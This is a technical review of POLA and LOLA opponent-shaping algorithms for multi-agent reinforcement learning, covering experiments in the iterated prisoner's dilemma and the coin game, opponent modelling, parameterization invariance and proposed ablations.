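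Averaging over visited states has two side effects. First, the candidate policies generate the sampled games, so the weights in the penalty change as the candidates change. The penalty in the published algorithm has no factor $\square$, so its gradient ignores this change. Second, once both agents nearly always cooperate, few sampled histories contain a defection, so the penalty does little directly to preserve the agents' response to one.

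### How POLA-DiCE reduces to LOLA-DiCE

If $M = 1$ and both penalties are zero, the imagined opponent takes $K$ ordinary gradient steps to some $\hat\phi^2$, and agent 1 then takes a single step:

$$\phi^1 = \theta^1 - \alpha_1\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\,\mathcal{L}^1(\theta^1, \hat\phi^2)$$

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA-DiCE in the DiCE paper as a more direct way to run LOLA on sampled games.

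POLA-DiCE with $M = K = 1$ is LOLA-DiCE for any values of the penalties, so the outer penalty doesn't have to be zero. As in outer POLA, the outer penalty has no gradient on the first outer step, and every value of $\beta_{\text{out}}$ therefore gives the same update when $M = 1$. The inner penalty has no effect on the first inner step for the same reason. The penalties affect the update only when the agent takes more than one outer or inner step.

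This limits how far POLA-DiCE can remove the dependence on the opponent's parameters. Zhao and colleagues used $K = 2$ in both main experiments, and two imagined steps are far from an exact inner minimisation. The first was an ordinary gradient step, so the penalty affected only the second. With their IPD settings, the penalty would cancel about 1% of the first step ($0.005 \times 10 \times 0.25$) for a single logit stored in a table at a probability of 0.5. For a network, to first order, this share is multiplied by the logit's diagonal entry in $G_2$, which can be much larger than 1.

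POLA takes many more outer steps than inner steps, with $M = 200$ outer steps. Zhao and colleagues found that adding outer steps mattered more than adding inner steps.

### Settings for the two experiments

All agents used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it overwrites. The networks had 64 hidden units and an additional input layer. Each batch contained 2,000 parallel games of 50 steps. The inner steps were plain gradient steps. For the outer steps, all agents used Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, with a learning rate of 0.003. The critic's learning rate was 0.0005.

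These settings differed between methods and games:

| Setting | LOLA-DiCE, IPD | POLA-DiCE, IPD | LOLA-DiCE, coin game | POLA-DiCE, coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps $K$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outer steps $M$ | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Inner learning rate | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| $\beta_{\text{in}}$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| $\beta_{\text{out}}$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 150 |

The commands that Silent-Zebra published run LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE with the same program, so differences between codebases don't affect the comparison. The commands also give the two methods nearly equal numbers of outer steps. In the IPD, LOLA-DiCE makes 20,001 updates of one outer step each, and POLA-DiCE makes 101 updates of 200 outer steps each, or 20,200 steps. In the coin game, LOLA-DiCE takes 50,001 outer steps and POLA-DiCE takes 50,200.

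Zhao and colleagues plot their results against outer steps. This slightly favours POLA-DiCE, which uses three batches of games per outer step, compared with two for LOLA-DiCE. Plotting against games instead would stretch POLA-DiCE's learning curves by a factor of 1.5, but Zhao and colleagues say this would not change their conclusions.

They also tried to make LOLA-DiCE work. In each game, they tested seven inner learning rates besides those in the table, from 0.005 to 0.2 in the IPD and from 0.001 to 0.2 in the coin game, and got similar or worse results. They also tried two inner steps and a few other learning rates for the outer step and the critic, but none of these changes produced more consistent reciprocity.

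The chosen settings don't suggest that POLA-DiCE succeeds only because it assumes the opponent takes a larger step. If the gradient stayed the same and the penalty had no effect, POLA-DiCE's two inner steps together would be a fifth as long as LOLA-DiCE's single step in the IPD and 13 times as long in the coin game. The LOLA-DiCE tests included inner learning rates close to both totals.

### Results in the full-history IPD

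The IPD experiment used $f = 1.33$ and 10 random seeds. It tested the trained policies in self-play and against an opponent that always defects. Neither test alone can show reciprocity, because a policy that always cooperates could score high in the first and one that always defects could score well in the second.

In self-play, POLA-DiCE agents cooperated with high probability, and their average reward was close to 0.33 per round, the reward for full cooperation. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned reciprocity but often learned to always defect, so their average reward was much lower.

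The second opponent was a fixed rule that always defects. Against it, an agent loses about 0.33 points each time it cooperates, and no policy can score above 0. An unconditional cooperator would average about −0.33 per round. Tit-for-tat would cooperate only in the first round, and average about −0.007 over 50 rounds. The POLA-DiCE agents scored close to 0, so they seldom cooperated with this opponent. Agents that used POLA-OM behaved similarly in both tests.

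The two tests rule out unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, but they cover very few of the possible histories. An agent could cooperate in the first round and then repeat the opponent's first move for the rest of the game. It would get a perfect score in self-play and lose only one round to the fixed defector, but an opponent could exploit it by cooperating once and then always defecting. Nothing suggests that POLA-DiCE learned this policy, but the scores alone don't rule it out.

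Lee and colleagues' POLA entrant played only matrix games and was based on outer POLA's exact updates for tabular policies, so their work does not test POLA-DiCE further.

### Results in the coin game

In the coin game, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour, the average score in self-play, and the score against an agent that always defects.

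The first two measures are closely related. Suppose both agents collect $n$ coins per step on average, and a share $q$ of them match the collector's colour. Each agent gains $n$ points from its own pickups and loses $2n(1-q)$ points from the other's, for a score of

$$n - 2n(1-q) = n(2q-1).$$

At a share of 0.9, the agents would score a fifth less than they would at full cooperation ($q = 1$).

POLA-DiCE agents collected a larger share of their own coins than LOLA-DiCE agents and scored close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 per step. LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to always defect, and their training was highly unstable after that.

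The fixed defector takes the shortest path to every coin, regardless of colour. An agent that left the defector's coins alone would lose 2 points each time the defector took one of the agent's. The POLA-DiCE agents defected against this opponent and scored close to 0, which Zhao and colleagues give as the optimum. Agents trained with POLA-OM also learned to reciprocate, though slightly less.

The coin-game result shows that POLA-DiCE can learn conditional cooperation when defecting takes more than a single action. Like the IPD result, it doesn't show whether the agents would forgive a defector that returned to cooperation, because the fixed defector never does.

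Silent-Zebra later fixed bugs in the code and updated the results of both experiments. In the IPD, POLA's new results were comparable to the published ones or slightly better. In the coin game, POLA-DiCE's results were comparable and POLA-OM's were better. The fixes did not affect LOLA-DiCE. The repository's coin-game command for POLA-DiCE, edited in July 2023, no longer matches the paper. It uses four inner steps instead of two, an inner learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.02, and batches of 1,000 games instead of 2,000. Reproducing the original figure therefore requires the settings in the paper's appendix.

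### Why LOLA's scores differ from the original ones

LOLA-DiCE's failure in the coin game may seem to contradict the 2017 paper, in which Foerster and colleagues reported that LOLA agents learned to cooperate there. Zhao and colleagues explain why the two sets of scores are not comparable:

- The original environment had bugs. When both agents reached a coin at the same time, for example, the red agent always got it. Zhao and colleagues say that such bugs make the original results irreproducible. In their version, both agents collect the coin.
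- The estimators differ, because the later experiments used LOLA-DiCE.
- The later experiments used shorter games, to save time and memory.
- The later policies used a GRU with more hidden units in place of a simpler recurrent network. This should let them represent more behaviours, but it may also make them harder to train.

The change of estimator alone probably did not put LOLA at a disadvantage. In the one-step IPD with tabular policies, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA-DiCE learned to cooperate using batches of 64 games. The original estimator did not learn stably at that size and needed batches of about 4,000. This comparison used only five runs per method and no neural networks, so it can't show how the estimators would compare in the coin game.

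Zhao and colleagues did not change these factors one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most. They found that POLA-DiCE learned reciprocity in the corrected game, while LOLA-DiCE did not, with the same network, estimator and batch size. This doesn't show that LOLA would fail with every recurrent network or in every version of the coin game.

### Computing costs and sensitive settings

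With the settings above, a POLA-DiCE agent plays 1.2 million simulated games per update (200 outer steps, each with three batches of 2,000 games). Over the 101 updates in the IPD, each agent plays about 121 million games of 50 rounds.

On one NVIDIA T4 or P100 graphics card, each seed took 8 to 10 hours in the full-history IPD and about 24 hours in the coin game. Most of the one-step IPD experiments took only minutes on CPUs. These times exclude the search for good settings, and Zhao and colleagues report that they used significantly more computing in total than the final figures required.

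An extra outer step takes time but little additional memory, because the program can discard its calculations once it has updated $\phi^1$. An extra inner step takes both time and memory, because the program has to keep the calculations from every inner step until it has differentiated through all of them. Memory use therefore grows with $K$, so on a given graphics card, more inner steps mean fewer games per batch and noisier estimates. The revised coin-game command uses twice as many inner steps and half as many games in each batch.

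The results are more sensitive to the inner learning rate and $\beta_{\text{in}}$ than to $\beta_{\text{out}}$. This makes sense because the inner loop takes only two steps, so where the imagined opponent ends up depends heavily on the learning rate. If the loop ran until it converged, $\beta_{\text{in}}$ would determine how far the opponent moved, and the learning rate would affect only how quickly the loop converged. Zhao and colleagues expect more inner steps to reduce this sensitivity.

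In the IPD, setting $\beta_{\text{out}}$ to 30, 100 or 200 gave similar results. This may be because Adam already limits updates enough that the strength of the penalty makes little difference. Adam usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 200 steps at 0.003 move a weight by roughly 0.6 at most. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not tune POLA-DiCE extensively in the IPD and think fewer outer steps would probably have been enough.

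### Reusing the sampled games

One way to reduce the cost is to take several gradient steps on the same batch of games, as PPO does. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of this for POLA, called POLA-DiCE-PPO. It replaces the log-probability of each action in $\square$ with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\phi(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played the games. At the old policy, the derivative of this ratio is the ordinary score, so the first gradient step is the same as before. On later steps, the ratio gives more weight to actions that have become more likely.

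The published algorithm reuses games only in the inner loop. The agent plays one batch for the first inner step, reuses it for the other inner steps, and then plays a new batch for the outer step. This reduces the number of batches per outer step from $K + 1$ to 2, which means a third fewer games when $K = 2$ and three fifths fewer when $K = 4$.

The outer loop has 200 steps, so reusing games there would save far more, but Zhao and colleagues found that doing so made reciprocity significantly less consistent. They note that reuse works only if the higher-order gradients calculated from the first batch remain accurate as the policy changes. The ratios correct for individual actions but not for the whole sequence that led to a state. If an agent's probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in every state, the ratio for each cooperation is 1.8, but a sequence of five cooperations becomes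 about 19 times as likely. The old batch has too few of these sequences, so the agent may misjudge the long-run effects of its replies.

Zhao and colleagues suggest playing new games every few outer steps as a compromise, or clipping the objective to discourage large policy changes, as another version of PPO does. They leave both to future work.

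## What happens when the opponent's parameters are hidden?

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's parameters to compute the imagined step $\theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2$. Often an agent can see only what its opponent does. Foerster and colleagues proposed a way around this in the 2017 LOLA paper. Agent 1 chooses a model of the opponent's policy and fits it to the actions $u^2_t$ that it has seen the opponent take in states $s_t$:

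$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta}\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta}(u^2_t\,|\,s_t)$$

The agent then uses the estimate $\hat\theta^2$ wherever the LOLA update requires $\theta^2$. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent keeps refitting the model to the most recent games. Zhao and colleagues argue that LOLA is ill-specified in this setting, because models that describe the same behaviour can lead to different updates.

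### Why observed actions don't determine the LOLA update

The likelihood above depends on the parameters only through the action probabilities. Two models that give the same probabilities in every state therefore fit any record of play equally well, however long it is. At best, the data identify the opponent's policy. LOLA's inner step also needs the matrix $G_2$, which the agent takes from whichever model it happened to choose:

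$$\tilde z^2 = z^2 - \eta\,\hat G_2\,\nabla_{z^2}L^2$$

Suppose both agents cooperate half the time in every state, with $f = 4/3$ and $\gamma = 0.96$. Agent 1 could model its opponent with a plain table or with the transformed table from Zhao and colleagues' opponent-modelling experiment, in which the parameter for mutual defection (DD) sets the logit after DD and is also subtracted, doubled, from each of the other four logits. Both models fit perfectly, so Agent 1's observations don't favour either one. For one learning step with $\eta = 1$, the plain table predicts that the opponent's probability of cooperating will fall to 0.38 after every outcome. The transformed table predicts that it will rise to 0.94 after DD and fall to 0.003 after the other three outcomes. Agent 1 would therefore want to influence the two modelled opponents in different ways.

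The real opponent does have some parameterization, so if it is a naive learner, one model may predict its next step correctly. But that model can't be identified from a single policy. Changes in the policy between updates would give some information about $G_2$, but neither LOLA's nor POLA's version of opponent modelling uses them for this purpose.

### What POLA still has to assume

In ideal POLA, the opponent's imagined step depends on its old policy, its loss and a penalty on the change in policy, but not on the matrix $\hat G_2$. In the example above, with $\beta_{\text{in}} = 3$ and equal weights on the five states, the exact solution lowers the opponent's probability of cooperating to about 0.06 after it has defected and 0.32 after it has cooperated. These probabilities are the same for the plain table and the transformed one, so the agent can use whichever is more convenient. Zhao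 and colleagues call this a major advantage of POLA when opponents' parameters are hidden.

The model class has to express the opponent's current policy. Strictly, it also has to express the policies the opponent might move to, because the minimisation searches only within that class. A model with a single cooperation probability for all states fits the opponent in the example perfectly, but it can't represent a policy that cooperates with probability 0.06 in some states and 0.32 in others. This problem doesn't arise in the one-step IPD, where a table can express every policy, but it could matter with neural networks.

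Agent 1 also has to know or learn the opponent's payoffs, because the inner problem contains the opponent's loss $L^2$. The inner problem assumes that the opponent treats agent 1's policy as fixed and makes one proximal update with penalty $\beta_{\text{in}}$. Agent 1 cannot determine the opponent's payoffs or update rule from the fitted policy. The fitted-model variant of POLA in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament likewise uses both payoff matrices and assumes that the opponent takes a naive gradient step.

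Ideal POLA's prediction can still be wrong, even though it doesn't depend on the model. If the opponent is a naive learner with the transformed table and $\eta = 1$, it will move to 0.94 and 0.003. LOLA would predict this exactly if given the true parameters, and POLA would not. But when the parameters are hidden, LOLA's prediction depends on a guess about them, while ideal POLA's doesn't.

### A test with a perfectly fitted model

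Zhao and colleagues tested the argument in the one-step IPD at $f = 1.33$. Both agents had plain tabular policies, and only the form of their opponent models varied between a plain table, a neural network and the transformed table. To keep estimation noise out of the comparison, the researchers assumed unlimited data for fitting, which is equivalent to learning the model directly from the opponent's policy.

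The version of POLA in this test took 100 to 200 inner steps with exact losses, then one outer step. The outer penalty has no effect on a single step, so LOLA and POLA both updated their own tabular policies by an ordinary gradient step and differed only in how they modeled the opponent's update. This experiment therefore tests the effect of $G_2$ much more directly than one with outer POLA, which has the opposite design.

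The table gives the average probabilities of cooperating that the agents learned.

| Rule | Opponent model | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| LOLA | Network | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LOLA | Transformed | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| POLA | Table | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| POLA | Network | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
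| POLA | Transformed | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

LOLA failed only with the transformed model, where its agents cooperated with probability 0.23 even after mutual cooperation. Their average policy is close to that of naive learners at the same $f$, as expected if the shaping term had nearly vanished. The published command for this case uses $\eta = 1$. At least near the start of training, this value sends the imagined opponent's probability of cooperating almost to zero in three of the four outcome states. Agent 1 then computes little gain from steering the opponent, as in the earlier change of basis.

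POLA learned to reciprocate with all three models. Its average policies with the table and the network agree to two decimal places. With the transformed model, the agents cooperated less often on the first move and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. Zhao and colleagues attribute the variation to using too few inner steps for full invariance.

Silent-Zebra's published commands run each setting ten times and use a different inner step size for each model:

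| Opponent model | LOLA inner step size | POLA inner step size | POLA inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Network | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Transformed | 1 | 0.15 | 200 |

So the experiment doesn't show that one can swap opponent models in POLA without retuning. But $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is 3 in all three cases, so the inner problem was the same each time and the tuning affected only how closely POLA approximated its solution. In LOLA, by contrast, the step size is part of the definition of the imagined opponent. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one value of $f$ and from a transformation that Zhao and colleagues chose to illustrate the difference.

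### Why a neural model did LOLA no harm

LOLA agents with neural network policies had mostly defected at the same $f$, but agents with tabular policies and neural models of each other learned to reciprocate. This result led Zhao and colleagues to suggest that the opponent's imagined step towards defection is less sensitive to parameterization than the agent's own step.

The earlier linear-layer example supports this, since sharing weights strengthened the push towards defection but kept it equal across the logits. An agent can correct for a stronger push with a smaller $\eta$, and the published value for the neural model is indeed a fifteenth of the one for the table. The transformed table raises one logit and lowers the others, which no choice of $\eta$ can correct. A fitted network could distort the imagined step just as badly, but this one evidently did not.

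These results also suggest that LOLA's trouble with neural policies in the one-step IPD comes mainly from the agent's own parameterization, $G_1$. Opponent modelling doesn't change $G_1$, because an agent always has access to its own parameters.

### POLA-OM with neural networks

For games that require recurrent networks, Zhao and colleagues combined POLA-DiCE, the version that learns from sampled games, with a fitted opponent model and called the result POLA-OM. Each round of training has three stages:

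1. The agents play real games with their current policies. Each agent sees the other's actions but not its parameters.
2. Each agent updates its model of the other by supervised learning. The model receives the history of the game as input and learns to predict the action that the opponent took. It keeps its weights from the previous round, so it only has to learn what has changed.
3. Each agent runs the POLA-DiCE update in a simulator, with the fitted model in place of the opponent.

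Between updates, the agents play 200 batches of 2,000 games. At 50 steps per game, this is 20 million steps of real play, in addition to the simulated games for the update. The opponent model has the same architecture as the agent's network and a learning rate of 0.005.

The agent also trains a second network to estimate the opponent's returns, using the opponent's rewards. POLA-OM therefore needs access to these rewards, but not to the opponent's parameters. Like POLA-DiCE, it also needs the game's rules. Zhao and colleagues note that a learned model of the environment could replace the rules, but they did not test one.

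In the full-history IPD, POLA-OM used the same settings as POLA-DiCE and achieved similar results, both in self-play and against the fixed defector.

In the coin game, POLA-OM agents reciprocated somewhat less than agents with direct access to each other's parameters. They also needed four inner steps instead of two, a $\beta_{\text{in}}$ of 10 instead of 5, and an inner learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.02. Zhao and colleagues say that the extra steps and stronger penalty make the update depend less on the opponent model, and that this helps in the coin game. Later bug fixes improved POLA-OM's coin-game results. Silent-Zebra's command after those fixes uses six inner steps and $\beta_{\text{in}} = 15$, but half as many games per batch.

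These experiments show that POLA-DiCE can work with a fitted model, but they are weaker evidence that invariance is the reason. Zhao and colleagues report no neural version of LOLA with opponent modelling for comparison, and they never gave the model a different architecture from the agent's. The two inner steps used in the IPD are also far too few to make the update independent of the model.

### Wrong policy or wrong parameters?

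A fitted model can mislead a shaper in two ways. Its estimate of the opponent's policy may be wrong because the data are noisy, the model doesn't yet reflect the opponent's latest changes, or some situations rarely occur. Even if the estimate is exact, the model may imply a different learning step from the one the opponent takes. More data help only with errors in the policy estimate. Switching from LOLA to ideal POLA removes the dependence on the model's parameters, but a wrong policy estimate will still produce a wrong update.

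In Foerster and colleagues' original coin game experiments, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to fit a model of the opponent instead. They attribute the drop to noise in the estimated parameters. They also point out that no agent could recover the true parameters, because an opponent could, for example, permute the weights of a layer without changing its behaviour. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two problems.

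Reordering a network's hidden units, as in that example, does not affect how the imagined step changes the policy, because it reorders the columns of the network's Jacobian $J$ but leaves $JJ^\top$ unchanged. But rescaling a unit's weights can change $JJ^\top$ without changing the policy. The drop from 80% to 60% could therefore come from this kind of redundancy, from errors in the estimated policy, or from both.

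Zhao and colleagues think noise from opponent modelling probably explains POLA-OM's weaker cooperation in the coin game. A shortage of data seems an unlikely cause in the IPD, because even if the agents defected in only 1% of rounds, 20 million rounds would contain about 200,000 replies to a defection. But a policy that depends on the whole history, or on the positions of two players and a coin, can behave differently in far more situations, and the opponent model has to predict its behaviour in all of them.

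Taking more inner steps makes POLA-OM less dependent on the model's parameters but leaves memory for fewer simulated games. Zhao and colleagues tried more than four inner steps in the coin game and did not find more consistent reciprocity, which they think may be due to the smaller batches.

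## Is invariance what produces the cooperation?

POLA makes two changes to LOLA. It measures distance between policies instead of parameters, and it works towards solving an optimisation problem instead of taking a single gradient step. POLA's agents reciprocate more often than LOLA's when the policies are neural networks, but that alone doesn't show which change is responsible. Zhao and colleagues attribute LOLA's failures with neural networks only "partly" to its sensitivity to parameterization.

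### Invariance without shaping

Suppose agent 1 keeps POLA's outer step but treats the opponent's policy as fixed:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \arg\min_{\phi} \Big( L^1(\pi_{\phi}, \pi_{\theta^2}) + \beta\, D(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_{\phi}) \Big)$$

A proximal naive learner's objective depends only on policies, so the invariance proof for ideal POLA covers it too, under the same assumptions. But the learner has no incentive to reward the opponent for cooperating, because its objective treats the opponent's policy as fixed. Against an opponent that plays at random, its best reply is to defect in every state, and it moves towards defection by the same amount in every parameterization, so invariance alone doesn't make it cooperate. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, note that naive reinforcement learners typically reach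 outcomes that both sides could improve on, even in the simplest social dilemmas.

Ideal POLA becomes this learner if the inner penalty $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is large enough, because the imagined opponent's policy then hardly changes. For two agents at random play, with the five states weighted equally, a large $\beta_{\text{in}}$ has about the same effect as an ordinary inner step of $\eta = 20/\beta_{\text{in}}$ in a plain table. Shaping outweighs the pull towards defection only when $\eta$ is at least a little above 1. By this estimate, ideal POLA would initially move towards defection at any $\beta_{\text{in}}$ above roughly 20, even though it is just as invariant there as at the value of 3 used in the opponent-modelling experiment.

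There is much more direct evidence that the shaping term matters, because researchers have tried leaving it out. LookAhead predicts the opponent's step without differentiating through it, and its agents defect. The original LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, kept the term that shapes the opponent's predicted move but dropped the one that adjusts agent 1's reply to it, as Letcher and colleagues point out. Its agents still learned tit-for-tat.

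### Shaping without invariance

LOLA with plain tables found tit-for-tat in every run at every $f$ above 1, so reciprocity doesn't require an invariant rule. Outer POLA did slightly worse with the same tables.

One reason the plain table works may be that distance in its parameters happens to resemble the policy distance that POLA uses. At a cooperation probability of 0.5 in every state, the Fisher matrix for five equally weighted states is 0.05 times the identity, so a natural gradient step points in the same direction as an ordinary one and is 20 times as long. The two steps diverge only as the policy becomes more deterministic. For the same derivative, the natural gradient moves a logit 2.8 times as far at a probability of 0.9 as it does at 0.5. LOLA in a plain table is therefore not invariant, but it starts out behaving much like an invariant rule.

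The converse is also possible, and it is worse for the causal claim. An invariant rule can include shaping and still fail. Recall the transformed table, in which a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ turns the parameters into logits and LOLA never finds tit-for-tat. Now define the distance between two policies with logits $z$ and $z'$ as

$$D_{\mathbf{Q}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\mathbf{Q}^{-1}(z - z')\big\|^2.$$

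A policy determines its logits, so this distance depends only on the policies. If both agents use it in their steps, each with its own $\mathbf{Q}$, and both losses are replaced by their linear approximations in the logits, the result is exactly the LOLA update in the transformed table. This rule meets the definition of invariance, but it would reproduce LOLA's failure in plain tables and in any network flexible enough to follow the update.

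Invariance therefore preserves a result across parameterizations, whether the result is good or bad. If a rule reciprocates with a plain table, an invariant version of it will also reciprocate with a network that can express the same policies. The reciprocation comes from the shaping term, together with a distance that gives enough weight to the difference between rewarding cooperation and cooperating regardless. The KL divergence seems to be such a distance in the IPD, but this doesn't follow from the invariance theorem.

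### What else changed for the recurrent networks

The comparison between LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE, in the full-history IPD and the coin game, says the least about invariance. Both methods use the same networks, but they differ in at least five other ways:

| What POLA-DiCE adds or changes | Did Zhao and colleagues try it in LOLA-DiCE? |
|---|---|
| 200 outer steps per update instead of 1 | No reported runs |
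| KL penalty on the agent's own change | No reported runs (no effect with one outer step) |
| KL penalty on the opponent's imagined change | No reported runs (no effect with one inner step) |
| Two inner steps instead of one | Yes, with no more consistent reciprocity |
| A different inner learning rate | Yes, including POLA-DiCE's values, with similar or worse results |

Given the last two rows, neither the second inner step nor the learning rate is likely to explain the gap by itself. The remaining candidates are the 200 outer steps and the penalties.

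The outer steps could help for a reason unrelated to parameterization. In the IPD, the two methods take almost the same total number of outer steps, but a LOLA-DiCE agent faces a new version of its opponent after each step, while a POLA-DiCE agent takes 200 steps against each version. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes a POLA step as an optimisation problem that gradient descent solves approximately. The real opponent is fixed during those 200 steps, so it can't drift towards defection, where it would be harder to influence, before the agent has learned a reciprocal policy. This is only a possible mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it.

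Some of Zhao and colleagues' observations fit the view that invariance is not the main cause of the cooperation. Outer steps mattered more than inner ones, reusing old games in the outer loop hurt reciprocity even though the KL penalty stayed in place, and the value of $\beta_{\text{out}}$ made little difference in the IPD. The penalty makes the exact outer problem depend on a distance between policies, so one might expect its strength to matter if invariance were the main cause. The small effect of $\beta_{\text{out}}$ is weak evidence, though, because updates of different lengths can lead to the same cooperative outcome and none of the reported runs set the penalty to zero.

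POLA-DiCE's invariance is also doubtful, partly because its inner loop is so short. Another reason is that its outer loop uses Adam, which rescales each parameter separately and so follows a different path after a change of basis. With enough steps, Adam would still reach the same minimum if there is only one, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how close it gets in 200 steps.

### Which matrix stops LOLA?

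The one-step IPD experiments are better suited to the question because they change the parameterization while keeping the learning rule fixed. LOLA learns to reciprocate with a plain table, but not with the equally expressive transformed one at any $f$ or step size that Silent-Zebra tried. The parameterization clearly causes this failure.

The opponent-modelling experiment narrows it down further, because it holds $G_1$ fixed and changes only $G_2$. Together, the two experiments give these results for LOLA at $f = 1.33$:

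| Agent's own policy | Opponent in the imagined step | What LOLA learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Plain table | Reciprocity |
| Plain table | Network | Reciprocity |
| Network | Network | Mostly defection |
| Plain table | Table transformed through DD | Mostly defection |
| Table transformed through CD | Table transformed through CD | Cooperation only after CD |

The second and third rows support Zhao and colleagues' view that the agent's own update is the more sensitive one. However, the step sizes also differ between these rows, so a run with a network for the agent and a table for the opponent would be a better test. The fourth row shows a limit to their view, because there $G_2$ alone is enough to stop LOLA.

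Outer POLA largely removes $G_1$ and keeps $G_2$, so it should do well with networks and less well with transformed tables, and the results broadly match this. At $f = 1.1$, its average policies with networks and with plain tables differ by at most 0.04 in any state, while those with transformed tables are much less reciprocal. Some dependence on parameterization also remains with networks, since their policies are more forgiving than those of plain tables at $f = 1.33$.

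The two matrices don't explain why outer POLA does so well with transformed tables in the easier games. It found something close to tit-for-tat at $f = 1.25$ and above, even though it still contained a distorted $G_2$, which was enough to make LOLA fail in the fourth row. Perhaps the long outer optimisation makes up for an inaccurate model of the opponent, in which case part of POLA's advantage isn't due to invariance.

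But the two experiments used different transformations, so there is another explanation. The parameter that shifts all the other logits belongs to CD in the training experiment and to DD in the opponent-modelling one. At random play and for a very small $\eta$, the choice makes no difference to the shaping term. With a longer step, the imagined opponents differ. One becomes likely to cooperate after agent 1 has exploited it, and the other after both have defected. The first may do less damage. Subtracting the effect of $G_2$ in one experiment from the total effect in the other therefore does not isolate the effect of $G_1$.

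Tuning blurs the picture as well, because outer POLA's penalty and number of updates also differed between plain and transformed tables.

### The runs that would separate the causes

To separate the policy distance from the extra optimisation, one would need four rules that share the same inner step:

| | One outer step | Many outer steps against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance between parameters** | LOLA | LOLA's objective plus a penalty on $\|\phi - \theta^1\|^2$ |
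| **Distance between policies** | LOLA with a natural gradient outer step | Outer POLA |

Zhao and colleagues compared the top left rule with the bottom right one. Neither the paper nor the published commands include the other two. Lee and colleagues did not test outer POLA's components separately, and no later ablation seems to do so. The paper's NeurIPS 2022 page has only the abstract, so it doesn't show whether reviewers asked for an ablation.

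The transformed table would be the best place to compare all four rules, because its logits are linear in its parameters, so a single natural gradient step cancels $G_1$ exactly without extra optimisation. If the natural gradient rule produced reciprocity and the rule with the parameter penalty did not, the policy distance would explain the cooperation. The opposite result would suggest that the long outer optimisation explains it. If each rule did better than LOLA but worse than outer POLA, both changes would matter. The test should also include the transformation through mutual defection, since nobody has reported how outer POLA performs under it.

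For recurrent networks, a first test could run POLA-DiCE with 200 outer and 2 inner steps and both KL penalties set to zero. This needs no new code, because Silent-Zebra's program already takes the penalties and the numbers of steps as settings. Ten seeds in the full-history IPD would take up to 100 hours on one graphics card. If the agents still learned to reciprocate, the penalties would not be necessary for the published result. If they did not, the penalties would matter, but perhaps only because they keep each update short. A second set of runs could test this by instead penalizing the squared change in the weights, which also keeps updates short but does not measure distance between policies.

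## Does the reciprocity hold up in other researchers' tests?

Zhao and colleagues tested their agents against their training partners and against a constant defector. POLA did well on both tests, but they leave much open about how its agents would treat other opponents. Four claims need separate evidence:

- Other researchers who run POLA get the results that Zhao and colleagues reported.
- POLA agents cooperate with copies of themselves.
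- POLA agents are hard to exploit, so an opponent can't gain by defecting.
- POLA agents cooperate with strangers, meaning agents that learned by a different rule.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an unconditional cooperator does well with copies of itself, but any opponent can exploit it. Agents that trained together may also have learned conventions that other agents don't share.

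A group at the research institute Mila and the University of Montreal tested trained coin-game agents in 2024. In 2026, Lee and colleagues reproduced outer POLA and entered a variant of it in a tournament. Both groups were proposing rival methods.

### Coin-game agents against themselves

*Best Response Shaping* reports on six POLA agents that the Montreal group trained with Silent-Zebra's code. The table gives the average reward per step over 32 games for each pairing, played in Zhao and colleagues' version of the coin game. The second row is the group's own method, which trains an agent against an approximate best response.

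| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.34 | −0.31 |

Against the defector, POLA agents lost only about a tenth as much as an unconditional cooperator and less than the rival method, which agrees with the original result. In self-play, however, they earned about two thirds of the score for full cooperation, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported scores close to the maximum of 1/3.

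The average combines very different results from separate training runs. Four of the six agents cooperated with themselves. The other two exploited unconditional cooperators and other POLA agents, and could not cooperate with themselves. If the first four earned about 0.33 each, the other two must have averaged about 0.03 for the mean to be 0.23. POLA may therefore produce good cooperators in most runs and fail badly in some, rather than produce moderate cooperation in every run.

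Two differences in procedure could also have lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues scored the two agents of a run against each other, which had adapted to each other throughout the run, whereas an agent that plays against itself faces a partner it never trained with. The settings may have differed too, because the coin-game command in the repository no longer matched the paper after July 2023.

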